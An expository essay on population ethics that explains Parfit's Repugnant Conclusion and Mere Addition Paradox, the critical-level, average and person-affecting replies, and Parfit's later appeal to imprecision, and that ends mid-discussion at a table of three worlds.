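# What Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion and Mere Addition Paradox show about the total view

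## How the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. It follows from the total view (or totalism), which holds that, other things being equal, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the conclusion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he derived it from the total view and took it as a strong reason to reject that view. His Mere Addition Paradox, presented later in the book, reaches nearly the same conclusion from premises that many opponents of the total view accept. Both arguments belong to population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be.

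### Ranking populations of different sizes

A population axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse when they may differ in who exists and how many people exist. An outcome here is a whole history of the world, so everyone who ever lives counts. Most writers describe an outcome by the number of people it contains and each person's welfare level, meaning how well that person's whole life goes for them. They hold everything else fixed, including whether people get what they deserve. Zero is the level at which a life stops being worth living, and a life barely worth living is just above it. Parfit doubted that anyone could measure these levels precisely, so exact numbers are only a convenience.

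Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, writes the two simplest rankings as formulas. For an outcome X:

- Total view: value of X = (number of people in X) × (average welfare level in X)
- Average principle: value of X = average welfare level in X

The formulas can disagree only when two outcomes contain different numbers of people, so moral thinking about a fixed population gives no guidance on which formula to choose.

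The total formula is much older than Parfit. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, and asked how far a utilitarian should encourage population growth. He thought that Malthusian economists stopped at the point where average happiness is highest. Sidgwick argued that growth should continue past that point as long as the happiness of the added people exceeds what the others lose, until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. He admitted that this had "a certain air of absurdity" to common sense, but attributed that to the show of exactness in the calculation. He does not discuss a vast population with very poor lives in this passage. The phrase "Total View" came later, and McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, credits it to the philosopher Jan Narveson.

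Parfit arrived at these formulas through a puzzle about identity. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl has a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and given that child a better start. Her son has a life worth living and would not have existed if she had waited, so her decision was not worse for him. Most people still think it would have been better if she had waited.

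The puzzle also arises for whole societies. A policy of using up resources might raise the quality of life slightly for three centuries and lower it greatly for many centuries after that. But a large policy changes who marries whom and when they conceive, so after three centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the alternative. The policy would then not have made the people living with depleted resources worse off. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem and concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

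If so, some principle must compare the lives in one outcome with the different lives in another. For outcomes with the same number of people, Parfit proposed that it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. The total view, the average principle and many other theories imply this. Parfit was looking for an account of beneficence, which he called Theory X, that would explain this claim, extend it to populations of different sizes and have acceptable implications in every case. The total view is an obvious candidate.

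### From A to Z

Parfit first compares two outcomes, A and B. In A, everyone is very well off. B has twice as many people, all somewhat worse off, perhaps because of overcrowded schools, more pollution and lower incomes, but each life in B is still more than half as good as a life in A. B therefore has the greater sum of welfare. For example, if A has ten billion people at level 100 and B has twenty billion at level 80, the sums are 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion.

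The same reasoning implies that C is better than B, D is better than C, and so on through the alphabet. If every step doubles the population and keeps four-fifths of the welfare level, the sum grows by 60 per cent each time, and after twenty-one steps the level has fallen from 100 to below 1. The series ends with Z, an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Parfit again compares welfare to milk, noting that the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

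A life could be barely worth living because its great joys just outweigh its great agonies. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) instead imagines that the people of Z don't suffer and have nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes".

The intermediate outcomes make the descent easy to picture, but the total view does not need them, because it ranks A against Z directly. Z is better whenever

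number of people in Z > (number of people in A × welfare level in A) ÷ welfare level in Z.

Ten billion lives at level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so on the total view any population of more than one trillion lives at level 1 would be better. At level 0.1, the threshold rises to ten trillion. However low the level in Z, as long as it is above zero, some possible population is large enough to be better. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit found "very hard to accept". The derivation assumes, as Greaves notes, that welfare levels behave like real numbers, so that enough small amounts add up to more than any large one. It also assumes a sufficiently wide range of possible outcomes.

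The average principle ranks A above Z because average well-being is far lower in Z, but Parfit rejected it because of what it implies about adding people whose lives are worth living. The total view still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion when recast as a principle about benefits to people. If causing someone to exist can benefit that person, the people of Z receive a greater total benefit than the people of A, even though each person's benefit is tiny.

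### Why Parfit thought the comparison a fair test

Moral philosophers often distrust far-fetched cases, and Parfit shared some of that distrust. Robert Nozick had objected to utilitarianism by imagining a Utility Monster, a being who gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Giving the monster all of humanity's resources would then produce the greatest sum of happiness. Parfit did not think this was a good objection. To outweigh the misery of billions of people, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best life anyone knows, and nobody can imagine such a life even dimly. If people could imagine it, they might be less sure that the monster had no claim to the resources.

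Z is another kind of utility monster. Its huge total of well-being comes from the number of lives it contains. Each of those lives is easy to imagine, and we need only suppose that there are very many of them.

No government will ever have to choose between A and Z. People need a good deal of food, shelter and care before their lives are worth living, and the resources spent on getting them to that point add nothing to the surplus of happiness over suffering. With the world's actual resources, a population like Z would therefore not produce the largest total surplus. Parfit called this impossibility merely technical, because Z would be possible under different assumptions about what resources there are, whereas a deeply impossible case would require a major change in the laws of nature.

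In the 1986 essay, he added an analogy with the view that nothing matters except preventing suffering. On that view, the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be the best outcome. Replying that nobody can bring this about would be no defence, because the view still implies that our inability is regrettable. Similarly, a believer in the total view has to regret that Z is out of reach.

A final way to avoid the conclusion relies on the words "other things being equal". If Z always came with another wrong, such as injustice between generations, one could accept that it has the greater sum but still judge it worse overall. Parfit answered by imagining a history in which every generation is like Z. Everyone who ever lives in that history is equally well off, so there is no injustice between generations, yet Z still seems worse than A.

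The argument against the total view is that it implies Z is better than A, but Z is worse than A, so the total view is false. The argument is valid and the derivation of its first premise leaves little to dispute, so a defender of the total view has to deny that Z is worse, as Huemer does in *In Defence of Repugnance*. Greaves understandably calls this the "key objection" to totalism, since it needs no rival theory or technical apparatus, and most people share the judgement it relies on when they first hear it.

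The conclusion is also a problem for non-utilitarians. McMahan points out that a morality can include a principle of adding up welfare alongside other principles, and Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, describe the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal. That does not mean that all such theories imply it, but they all need some way of ranking A against Z, and any that rank by the sum of welfare do imply it.

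### A ceiling on the value of quantity

The obvious way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to let extra lives count for less as their number grows, but this works only if their total value has a limit. If successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit, so a large enough Z is still better than A. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never passes 2. Parfit considered a view on which the value of quantity within any period has such a limit, while a higher quality of life is always better. He gave A ten billion people with this view in mind, since most people drawn to it would say that a world of several billion has, for practical purposes, already reached the limit. Moving from A to Z would then greatly lower the quality of life without any gain from the larger population.

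Suffering creates a problem for a ceiling on the value of good lives. Parfit compares two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. Each person in the larger hell suffers slightly less, but that hell is surely much worse. If the badness of suffering had a ceiling, then past some point further people in agony would make practically no difference, which Parfit found far less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. That leaves a view with a ceiling on the value of good lives but none on the badness of suffering.

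Even wonderful lives contain some intense pain. If all such pain counted against an outcome without limit, while the value of good lives was limited, a huge population with lives far better than ours could be worse than ten billion people with lives like ours. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He avoided it by supposing that suffering in an extra life does not make the outcome worse if the life as a whole is worth living, so that only lives not worth living count against an outcome without limit.

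That still leaves what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. Imagine an enormous population, nearly all of whom have a far higher quality of life than most people today. One person in every ten billion has a disease that causes suffering and makes life not worth living. Suppose the good features of a century can be worth at most 1,000 units, ten billion flourishing people are enough to reach that limit, and each wretched life subtracts 1 unit.

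| How 5,000 groups of ten billion live | Good features | Wretched lives | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group in each of 5,000 centuries | 5,000 × 1,000 | −5,000 | 4,995,000 |
| All the groups in a single century | 1,000 | −5,000 | −4,000 |

The lives are the same in number and quality. The outcome is very good if they are spread over the centuries, but worse than if none of these people had existed if they are all lived in a single century. Inequality cannot explain the difference, since one person in ten billion is much worse off than the rest in both cases. Parfit wrote that he could not believe this conclusion, and he gave up the ceiling.

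One might try to keep the view by applying a single ceiling to the value of good lives across all of history, which removes the oddity about timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a problem with this. A million people with very high welfare and one person with a life not worth living seem to make a good population. But if both groups are repeatedly enlarged in the same proportion, the value of the good lives levels off, while the disvalue of the bad lives has no limit and keeps growing. Eventually, a population with exactly the same proportions counts as bad just because it is larger.

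### The Valueless Level

Parfit's other repair removes the ceiling and changes which lives add value to an outcome. A life below a certain welfare level, which he called the Valueless Level, does not make the outcome better, even if it is well worth living for the person who has it. As welfare falls toward this level, the value a life adds to the outcome can gradually drop below its value to the person, reaching zero at the Valueless Level. If the lives in Z are below that level, no number of them can make Z better than A.

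The Repugnant Conclusion then returns at a higher level of welfare. Above the Valueless Level, the value of quantity has no limit, so a large enough population of lives just above that level must be better than ten billion excellent ones. A related family of theories subtracts a fixed critical level from every life's welfare before adding. If the critical level is 20, ten billion lives at level 100 contribute 80 each, or 800 billion in all. A life at level 21 contributes 1, so any number of such lives above 800 billion is better. Lives between 0 and 20 make an outcome worse on these theories and add nothing on Parfit's version, but both lead to a weaker repugnant conclusion.

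How bad this is depends on what life at level 21 is like. If the Valueless Level is set high enough, lives just above it are good ones, but Parfit showed that raising the level makes another implication harder to accept. Suppose that in some future, for every person whose life is not worth living, ten billion people have lives just below the Valueless Level. Those ten billion lives add no value, the one sufferer's life counts against the outcome, and with enough people the future is worse than no future at all. If the level is close to zero, that verdict is perhaps tolerable, but the lives that can outweigh A are then nearly as poor as those in Z. If the level is 60, the outweighing lives may be decent, but a long future of people at level 59, with one person in ten billion whose life is not worth living, is worse than extinction.

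The Lexical View, on which no number of mediocre lives is as good as a single blissful one, leads to close variants of both results. Parfit thought all of these were milder than the conclusions they replaced, but still implausible. He finished the book without finding Theory X, though he believed that he or others could find it. Until someone did, he thought, people would keep holding beliefs about future generations that they could not justify and knew to be inconsistent.

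## The paradox and its first step: adding people with lives worth living

Someone who rejects the total view because of Z may still hold the more modest belief that doubling a very well-off population while somewhat lowering everyone's quality of life would make things worse. The Mere Addition Paradox challenges that belief without relying on the total view. Parfit adds a third outcome, A+, to A and B. A+ contains the people of A, with the same lives they have in A, and a second group of equal size who are worse off but whose lives are well worth living.

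| Outcome | People and welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 50 | 1.5 trillion | 75 |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1.6 trillion | 80 |

Parfit thought that most people would believe all of the following:

1. A+ is not worse than A.
2. B is better than A+, since the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses.
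3. B is worse than A.

These beliefs are inconsistent. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. Similarly, if Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is not shorter than Carl, then Ann cannot be shorter than Carl.

Moral principles often conflict without being inconsistent. Someone who values both equality and the sum of benefits, for example, has to weigh them when they conflict. But each of the three beliefs is already a judgment made after such weighing, so because they conflict, at least one of them is false.

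The paradox is a different argument from the Repugnant Conclusion, though writers often conflate them. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), which encodes the paradox in a formal logic, presents it as a smaller version of the Repugnant Conclusion, and Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, goes from A through A+ and B to Z in an opening paragraph. The Repugnant Conclusion is an objection to a theory, while the paradox is a clash between beliefs that people hold whether or not they have a theory, and nobody in A, A+ or B has a life like those in Z. The paradox doesn't trouble a believer in the total view, because by the totals in the table A+ is better than A and B is better than both, which makes the third belief false. Reaching Z requires repeating the move from A to B many times, which takes further premises.

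As Parfit points out, any two of the three beliefs can be used to argue against the third, so this kind of argument can't show which one to drop. For example, if A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A. But to reject the first belief, that A+ is not worse than A, one has to compare A and A+ without relying on B and find A+ worse.

### Why A+ seems no worse than A

Mere addition occurs when extra people exist who have lives worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. Parfit sets his example in a century before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A+, one group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, and a worse-off group lives in the Americas. Neither group knows that the other exists, so neither can be treating the other unjustly. In A, the Americas are uninhabited, perhaps because the Bering Strait opened before anyone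 had walked across. If A+ is worse than A, it would have been better if the Americas had stayed empty, and Parfit asks why the people there should be "such a blot on the Universe".

The first belief is only that A+ is not worse than A. Someone who sees no value in extra lives, and so denies that A+ is better, can still accept this belief.

Some people may feel they have no view about whether a group of people should have existed. For them, Parfit describes A + Hell, in which the extra people are innocent and in such torment that they would all kill themselves if their torturers let them. Everyone agrees that this is worse than A, so we can compare A with a larger population. A + Hell is worse because life is so bad for the extra people, whereas the extra people in A+ have lives worth living.

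A critic may object that the addition turns out badly for the original group. We accept A+ on the ground that the extra people harm no one, but in B the original group has dropped from 100 to 80. Parfit answers by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in, say, the ninth century, and that it never turned into B. The better-off group then loses nothing, and we can still ask whether it was bad that the others lived. We can ask separately whether a change to B would have been an improvement.

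The two groups don't need to be separate either. In another version, Parfit puts both in one society and supposes that the second group is worse off because its members are incurably deaf. It is at least as hard to believe that these people should never have existed.

### The average principle

Average welfare is 100 in A and 75 in A+, so A+ is worse on the average principle. This is the simplest way to deny the first step, but the principle has strange implications in other cases. It implies that the best possible history might be one in which only Adam and Eve ever live. Parfit could see some sense in preferring this to a history in which a billion billion other people live instead, with lives almost as good. But he thought it absurd to say that history would be worse if those people lived in addition to Adam and Eve, who would still have their wonderful lives.

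If the average includes everyone who ever lives, the value of having a child today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The happier they were, the more likely a new child is to lower the average, yet their happiness should have no bearing on whether people have children now.

Leaving the dead out of the average creates other problems. If the average covers only the people who live after we act, we could improve the outcome by killing everyone except the best-off. Including everyone alive now or later avoids that result, but Parfit gives another case. Suppose that for many centuries people in every nation will have lives well worth living, and that the French will have the best lives. Then a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough antidote for France. All other nations die out. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would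 have been, because they lose the art, literature and technology of other countries. The average is still higher, because billions of people whose lives would have been good, but less good than those of the French, never exist. The average principle therefore implies that it is better if only France survives.

The principle can also favour creating people whose lives are terrible. In a case called Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing, and they truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. If the victims are at level −100 and their children would be at −90, each birth raises the average, so on this principle the victims ought to have children. This objection does not depend on the judgement about A+, so the average principle gives little support to anyone who wants to deny the first step.

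### Inequality

A+ contains inequality and A does not, so one might appeal to maximin, the principle that the best outcome is the one whose worst-off people are best off. By this principle, A is better than A+, because the worst-off people are at 100 in A and at 50 in A+.

Parfit replies that the worst-off group in an outcome can be better off in two ways. The badly off people may have better lives, or they may not exist, so that a more fortunate group becomes the worst-off. Only the first is possible in a population of fixed size, and maximin gets its appeal from such cases. A's worst-off group is better off than A+'s only in the second way. If that counted as an improvement, it would be better still for the next worst-off group not to exist, and so on until only the best-off were left. In the 1986 essay, Parfit notes that we might then have to hope that in future only the best-off nation,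 such as the Norwegians, has children, even if this made the Norwegians worse off.

Another egalitarian argument doesn't rely on maximin. If extra lives have no value in themselves, A+ is in no way better than A, and it is in one way worse because some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, so it must be worse overall. Parfit accepts that the inequality is a bad feature of A+, but denies that every way of avoiding it would make things better. It would be better if the extra people existed and were as well off as everyone else, but not if they had never existed. He had already made the same point about suffering within lives that are worth living. A painful illness is bad in a long and happy life, and it would be better if the person had never fallen ill, but it doesn't follow that it would be better if the person had never been born.

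An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad even when it is bad for no one can still reject this. Rendall calls it "pointless, if not downright perverse" to prefer the smaller population for the sake of an equality that benefits no one. That seems right as a reply to someone who cares about equality because of how the worse-off fare, but it only restates the disagreement with someone who cares about how equally welfare is distributed for its own sake.

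The philosopher Larry Temkin argued that how bad an inequality is depends on what it is compared with, so the inequality in A+ might count against it in a comparison with B but not in a comparison with A. Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, rejects this view of equality. Even if Temkin is right, his view gives no reason to reject the first step, and the difficulty lies instead in how the comparisons combine.

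A related complaint is that the poorer lives make A+ a less perfect world. Rendall compares this to saying that a Norman Rockwell in the local museum reduces the value of the *Mona Lisa*.

### Critical levels and the Bad Level

Critical-level theories, which avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's welfare, can also deny the first step. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), the simplest version has this formula:

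value of an outcome = sum of (welfare − critical level) for each life = total welfare − (critical level × number of people).

How much this helps with the paradox depends on where the level is. Here are the values of the three outcomes, in billions:

| Critical level | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| 55 | 450 | 400 | 500 |
| 70 | 300 | 100 | 200 |

A critical level of 10 gives the same order as the total view. With a critical level of 55, A+ is worse than A, but B is still better than A. B is worse than A only if the critical level is above 60, which implies that people at level 60 make the world worse by existing, even though their lives are more than half as good as the excellent lives in A.

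In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2024) derives the general form of another awkward implication of high critical levels. If the level is 70, a world with one person at exactly 70 has a value of zero, while any population at 69 has a negative value. The one-person world is therefore better than a population of any size at 69.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a threshold based on what lives contain. He calls a life restricted if it seriously lacks one or more of the major things that usually make human lives valuable, and he thinks it undesirable in itself that anyone lives such a life, even if it is worth living on the whole. Parfit points out that parenthood is one of those major things, yet it isn't bad that infertile people with good lives exist, or that blind people with lives well worth living exist. The proposal becomes plausible only for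 lives so diseased or deprived that they are not close to being well worth living. Parfit calls the upper limit of such lives the Bad Level. If the extra people in A+ are at or below it, A+ is worse than A and the paradox does not arise. But he describes lives that bad as "crimped and mean", which hardly fits people at level 50, whose lives are well worth living.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

A positive critical level also leads to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are worth living. Suppose the critical level is 10, and compare two additions to the same population:

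- 100 people at level 5 contribute 100 × (5 − 10) = −500.
- 10 people at level −20 contribute 10 × (−20 − 10) = −300.

Creating ten people who would be better off never having lived does less damage than creating a hundred people who are glad to be alive, so it is better to create the ten.

The average principle has the same implication. Huemer gives an example in the blog post *In Defense of Repugnance*. Suppose there are a million people at level 100, and we can add either a million people at −10, which lowers the average to 45, or two million people at +10, which lowers it to 40. The average principle implies that we should add the miserable people. Huemer notes that the conclusion follows if average welfare has any weight, so combining the average principle with other principles doesn't avoid it.

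Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, contends that the Sadistic Conclusion may threaten critical-level theories less than it appears to. This view has some merit, because a critical-level theorist already believes that lives at level 5 make the world worse, and should not be surprised that enough small losses add up to more than a few large ones. The controversial claim was that lives at level 5 are a loss. Still, many people who could barely accept that claim in the abstract will want to give it up when they see what it implies.

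Sakamoto shows that we can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions while treating everyone impartially, never counting a transfer from richer to poorer as a loss, and always counting it as better if someone gains and no one loses. But we then have to give up one of two other principles.

The first principle is that, if everyone else's welfare rises enough, adding one person at level zero does not make things worse overall. Sakamoto constructs a ranking that violates this principle by adding two quantities. One grows with total welfare but has a ceiling. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which drops to zero if anyone is at or below zero. If the first quantity is close to its ceiling, the geometric mean determines the order of the outcomes in the paradox. It is 100 in A, about 71 in A+ and 80 in B, so A ranks first and A+ last, and the first step fails. Under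 this ranking, a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people can also lose most of its value when one person is added whose life is neither good nor bad for them.

The other principle is continuity, which rules out sudden reversals in the ranking when people's welfare changes only slightly. The alternative that drops continuity compares the negative lives in two outcomes first and uses the positive ones only to break a tie. No amount of extra happiness for others can then offset one person's life that is slightly below zero. Sakamoto calls both results unacceptable.

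### When B is also possible

Parfit credits the philosopher Michael Tooley and the economist Michael Woodford, among others, with a different objection, that A+ is no worse than A if it could not change into B, but worse if it could. The first belief would then be true when A and A+ are the only possibilities and false when B is also possible.

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops a theory on which something like this holds for choices. The theory is person-affecting, meaning roughly that it judges choices by how they affect particular people. A person's peak is the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, with non-existence counting as zero. The harm to someone who exists in an outcome is the gap between their peak and their welfare in that outcome. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm.

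To apply this, one has to decide who in one outcome corresponds to whom in another. Meacham matches as many people as possible, whatever their biological origins, and among the matchings that do this chooses one that keeps the harm lowest. With the numbers for A, A+ and B, and assuming that none of these people exist yet, the harms in billions are:

| Options | Harm in A | Harm in A+ | Harm in B | Permissible |
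|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | 0 | 0 | – | A and A+ |
| A+, B | – | 300 | 200 | B |
| A, B | 0 | – | 200 | A |
| A, A+, B | 0 | 300 | 200 | A |

When only A and A+ are available, the extra people are as well off as they could be, so creating them harms no one. When B is also available, they could have been at 80, so leaving them at 50 harms each of them by 30. The theory matches the three beliefs when only two outcomes are available, and still gives a definite answer when all three are.

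Meacham's view requires giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On this principle, if two options are both permissible when they are the only ones, adding a third should not make one of them wrong and leave the other permissible. Meacham gives it up willingly, and proves that anyone who keeps all three pairwise verdicts and thinks that some option is always permissible must do the same. A simpler case makes this easier to accept. It seems permissible either to create nobody or to create a person at wellbeing level 5. If we could also create the same person at level 10, creating them at level 5 looks wrong, while creating nobody still looks fine.

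The theory has its own problem, which is that happy people never count in favour of creating them, while unhappy people count against it. If we must choose between creating nobody and creating two people, one at +5 and the other at −5, we must create nobody, however high the first person's welfare is raised. Critics have argued that on such a view humanity ought to stop having children, since some future people will have lives not worth living. Meacham replies that intuitions about extinction are mixed with other concerns, such as the survival of the species, and that in realistic cases not having children may also cause harm.

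Parfit replies that the appeal to available options confuses what someone ought to do with which outcome is better. What someone ought to do may well depend on what else they could do, but nobody chose whether the Americas would be inhabited in the ninth century. If A+ was the actual state of the world and never changed into B, it is hard to see how the mere possibility of that change could mean that the Americans should never have existed. Meacham answers that questions about which outcome is better are interesting only insofar as they bear on what we ought to do. Parfit thinks that our beliefs about what to do often rest partly on our beliefs about which outcomes are bad, such as an earthquake that kills thousands. If Parfit is right, Meacham has a consistent guide for someone choosing between A, A+ and B, but has not settled how good those outcomes are.

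### The separateness of persons

Rendall accepts the first step and explains the paradox by the way we add up welfare within a life and between lives. When welfare is equal within each of two worlds, we can compare the worlds by asking which lives we would rather live, one after another. The descent from A to Z includes a last world, J, in which life is still clearly satisfactory. If no amount of extra time in a drab life could make up for losing a satisfactory one, then one life in J is preferable to any number of lives in the next world, K, so J is better than K.

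J+ adds to J some worse-off people whose lives are still worth living, and it is at least as good as J. But between J+ and K, some people gain and others lose, so we can no longer treat them all as one person living many lives. In Rendall's analogy, every Italian would rather go to the opera once than have any amount of beer. A government choosing between giving everyone a ticket and giving everyone beer should buy the tickets, but it should not take away everyone's beer money so that one more person can hear *Don Giovanni*. Likewise, K is better than J+ when it gives a larger total benefit to people who are worse off.

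All three beliefs are then true of J, J+ and K, and Rendall concludes that "better than" is not always transitive. Unlike the appeal to available options, this view does not imply that J+ becomes worse than J when K is possible.

The weak point is the claim that no number of lives in K is as good as one in J. The two kinds of life might differ by only a pricked thumb, which hardly seems enough to separate a satisfactory life from an unsatisfactory one. Rendall replies that the boundary is vague, and that someone determined to have a satisfactory life could reasonably stop while it is still clearly satisfactory, much as a dieter might refuse a chocolate that would make no noticeable difference. Rendall offers this to explain how the paradox arises, but does not claim to have solved it.

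## The second step and the chain: equalising welfare and repeating the argument

B and A+ contain the same number of people, so comparing them avoids the difficulties of comparing populations of different sizes. Moving from A+ to B raises ten billion people from 50 to 80 and lowers the other ten billion from 100 to 80. Each worse-off person gains 30 and each better-off person loses 20, so total welfare rises by 100 billion, and the gap of 50 between the groups disappears. Equality and total welfare often conflict, because helping the worse-off can take more from the better-off than it gives, but here both favour B.

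In A+ an uncrossed ocean separates the two groups, so Parfit first imagines Divided B, in which slow changes in the environment have brought both groups to the same level while they still can't communicate. Divided B is clearly as good as B. To answer the objection that equality matters only within a society, Parfit asks us to imagine that we know of two people, Rich and Poor, whose societies have no contact. We can either stop Rich's life from getting worse or give Poor a larger benefit, which would raise Poor to the level that Rich would fall to. Most people think it would be better to help Poor. Even if equality did not count across the ocean, B would still have a greater sum of welfare than A+.

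### The Elitist View

Anyone who denies that B is better than A+ must think that a loss of 20 for each of the best-off people matters more than a gain of 30 for each of an equal number of worse-off people. Parfit calls this the Elitist View, because it gives more weight to the fortunes of the best-off than to those of the worst-off. Its extreme form, maximax, gives the best-off absolute priority.

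A person can think B is worse than A without being an elitist. Suppose lives at 80 are below the Valueless Level and so add nothing to an outcome's value. B is then worse than A, but it can still be better than A+, because concern for equality and people's welfare may override the claim about which lives have value. An elitist version of this view would oppose redistribution only when it brought the best-off below some special level. Parfit finds even this hard to believe when applied to the actual world. If some Europeans were just above that level, a loss that took them below it would count for more than a far greater gain to malnourished children in Africa.

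### Repeating the argument

If A+ is better than A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A. We can then treat B as we treated A. Add twenty billion people at level 40, bring everyone to 64, and the result is C, with forty billion people. Further rounds in the same proportions retrace the earlier descent from A to Z:

| Rounds completed | People | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (A) | 10 billion | 100 |
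| 1 (B) | 20 billion | 80 |
| 5 | 320 billion | 32.8 |
| 10 | 10.2 trillion | 10.7 |
| 15 | 328 trillion | 3.5 |
| 21 | 21 quadrillion | 0.92 |

This time we reached the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. We need only accept that adding people with lives worth living makes an outcome better, and reject elitism.

But many people believe only that A+ is not worse than A, and this weaker belief does not support the chain. Parfit denies that anything not worse than A must be at least as good as A. His example is a literary prize with three candidates, a Novelist and two Poets. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but neither is better or worse than the Novelist. The Novelist and the First Poet can't be exactly equal, because the Second Poet would then be better than the Novelist. Parfit calls their relation rough comparability and thinks it needn't be due to ignorance.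 Even someone who knew everything about Proust and Keats could not show that they were exactly equally great.

Giving the extra people in A+ somewhat better lives improves A+, but the improved version may still be neither better nor worse than A.

"Not worse than" is therefore not transitive. The First Poet is not worse than the Novelist, and the Novelist is not worse than the Second Poet, yet the First Poet is worse than the Second. The paradox's argument implies that B is not worse than A and that C is not worse than B. It does not follow that C is not worse than A, so these steps cannot be chained together.

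### Making the original people better off

Parfit's second version of the paradox closes this gap. A+ now contains two groups of ten billion people, both extremely well off. In New A, both groups are even better off, and a great many other groups live on distant planets with lives just above the Bad Level. New A seems better than A+, not just no worse, because it is better for everyone in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living.

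The rest of the chain consists of equalising steps, in which the best-off lose a little and an equally large worse-off group gains several times as much. The 1986 essay gives levels for a similar case, in which the original groups rise to 105 and the added groups live at 45. Equalising alone could not take everyone below 45, so Parfit repeats the procedure, raising the best-off and adding people at a lower level each time, until every life is barely worth living. Every step in the argument is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, unlike "not worse than".

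This also separates the argument from the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain supposedly makes no difference to whether something is a heap. Each step towards the Repugnant Conclusion makes the outcome better.

The equalising steps would become less convincing later in the chain if equality mattered less when everyone is badly off. Parfit knew of nobody who believed this, and people who vary the weight of equality usually give it more weight among the badly off. In his third version, the groups are successive periods of human history, so the only inequality is between generations.

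### The loss of Mozart

In the 1986 essay, Parfit looks for an answer in what is lost along the chain. By the end, people have only muzak and potatoes. Perhaps the world loses Mozart's music in the first equalising step, Haydn's in the next, and Venice and Verona in later ones. The best-off need not lose much welfare at any step, since many extra performances of Haydn could nearly make up for a few lost performances of Mozart. Parfit suggests that losing one of the best things in life might make the outcome worse, even if the change greatly benefits people overall. He calls this view perfectionism. It differs from elitism, which is about protecting the best-off people.

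Perfectionists have to object early in the series. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and it would be absurd to deny the worst-off great benefits in order to keep it.

The view is easier to accept within a single life. Parfit would prefer a century of ecstasy to an eternity of muzak and potatoes, although every day of the drab life would be worth living. This preference is a case of lexical superiority, in which some amount of one good is better than any amount of another.

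The difficulty for perfectionism is that music ranges fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, and other composers are nearly as good as Haydn. If enough of each kind of music can make up for losing the kind just above it, enough muzak can make up for losing Mozart. To avoid this conclusion, perfectionists must hold that some music is worth more than any amount of music that is almost as good. Parfit admitted that perfectionism sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, but he thought it less objectionable than elitism and could see no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

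### Imprecision

Thirty years later, Parfit (2016) tried to solve this problem in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* by developing his idea of rough comparability, which he now called imprecision. He argued that when two things are very different in kind, there may be no exact truth about how much better one is. Einstein was a greater genius than many bad composers, and Bach than many bad scientists, but Einstein and Bach could not be precisely equal. They may be imprecisely equal, meaning that neither is greater, though someone slightly greater than one of them need not be greater than the other.

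Suppose each population in a series is larger than the one before and has slightly worse lives. If neighbouring populations are imprecisely equally good, no single step is an improvement, and a population far down the series can still be worse than the first. Parfit gives the example of people who stop developing at twelve, or eleven, and so on down to infancy. The best adult lives need not be lexically superior to the best lives of people who stop at twelve, nor those lives to the best lives of people who stop at eleven. But the best adult lives can still be lexically superior to any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures.

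This answers an argument that simply assumes that larger numbers can make up for any slight loss of quality. Mere addition gives us a reason to believe that assumption, as Parfit shows with three worlds, where N is any large number:

| World | Level of N people | Level of a million times N other people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist |
| Raised A Plus | 101 | 95 |
| B | 99 | 99 |

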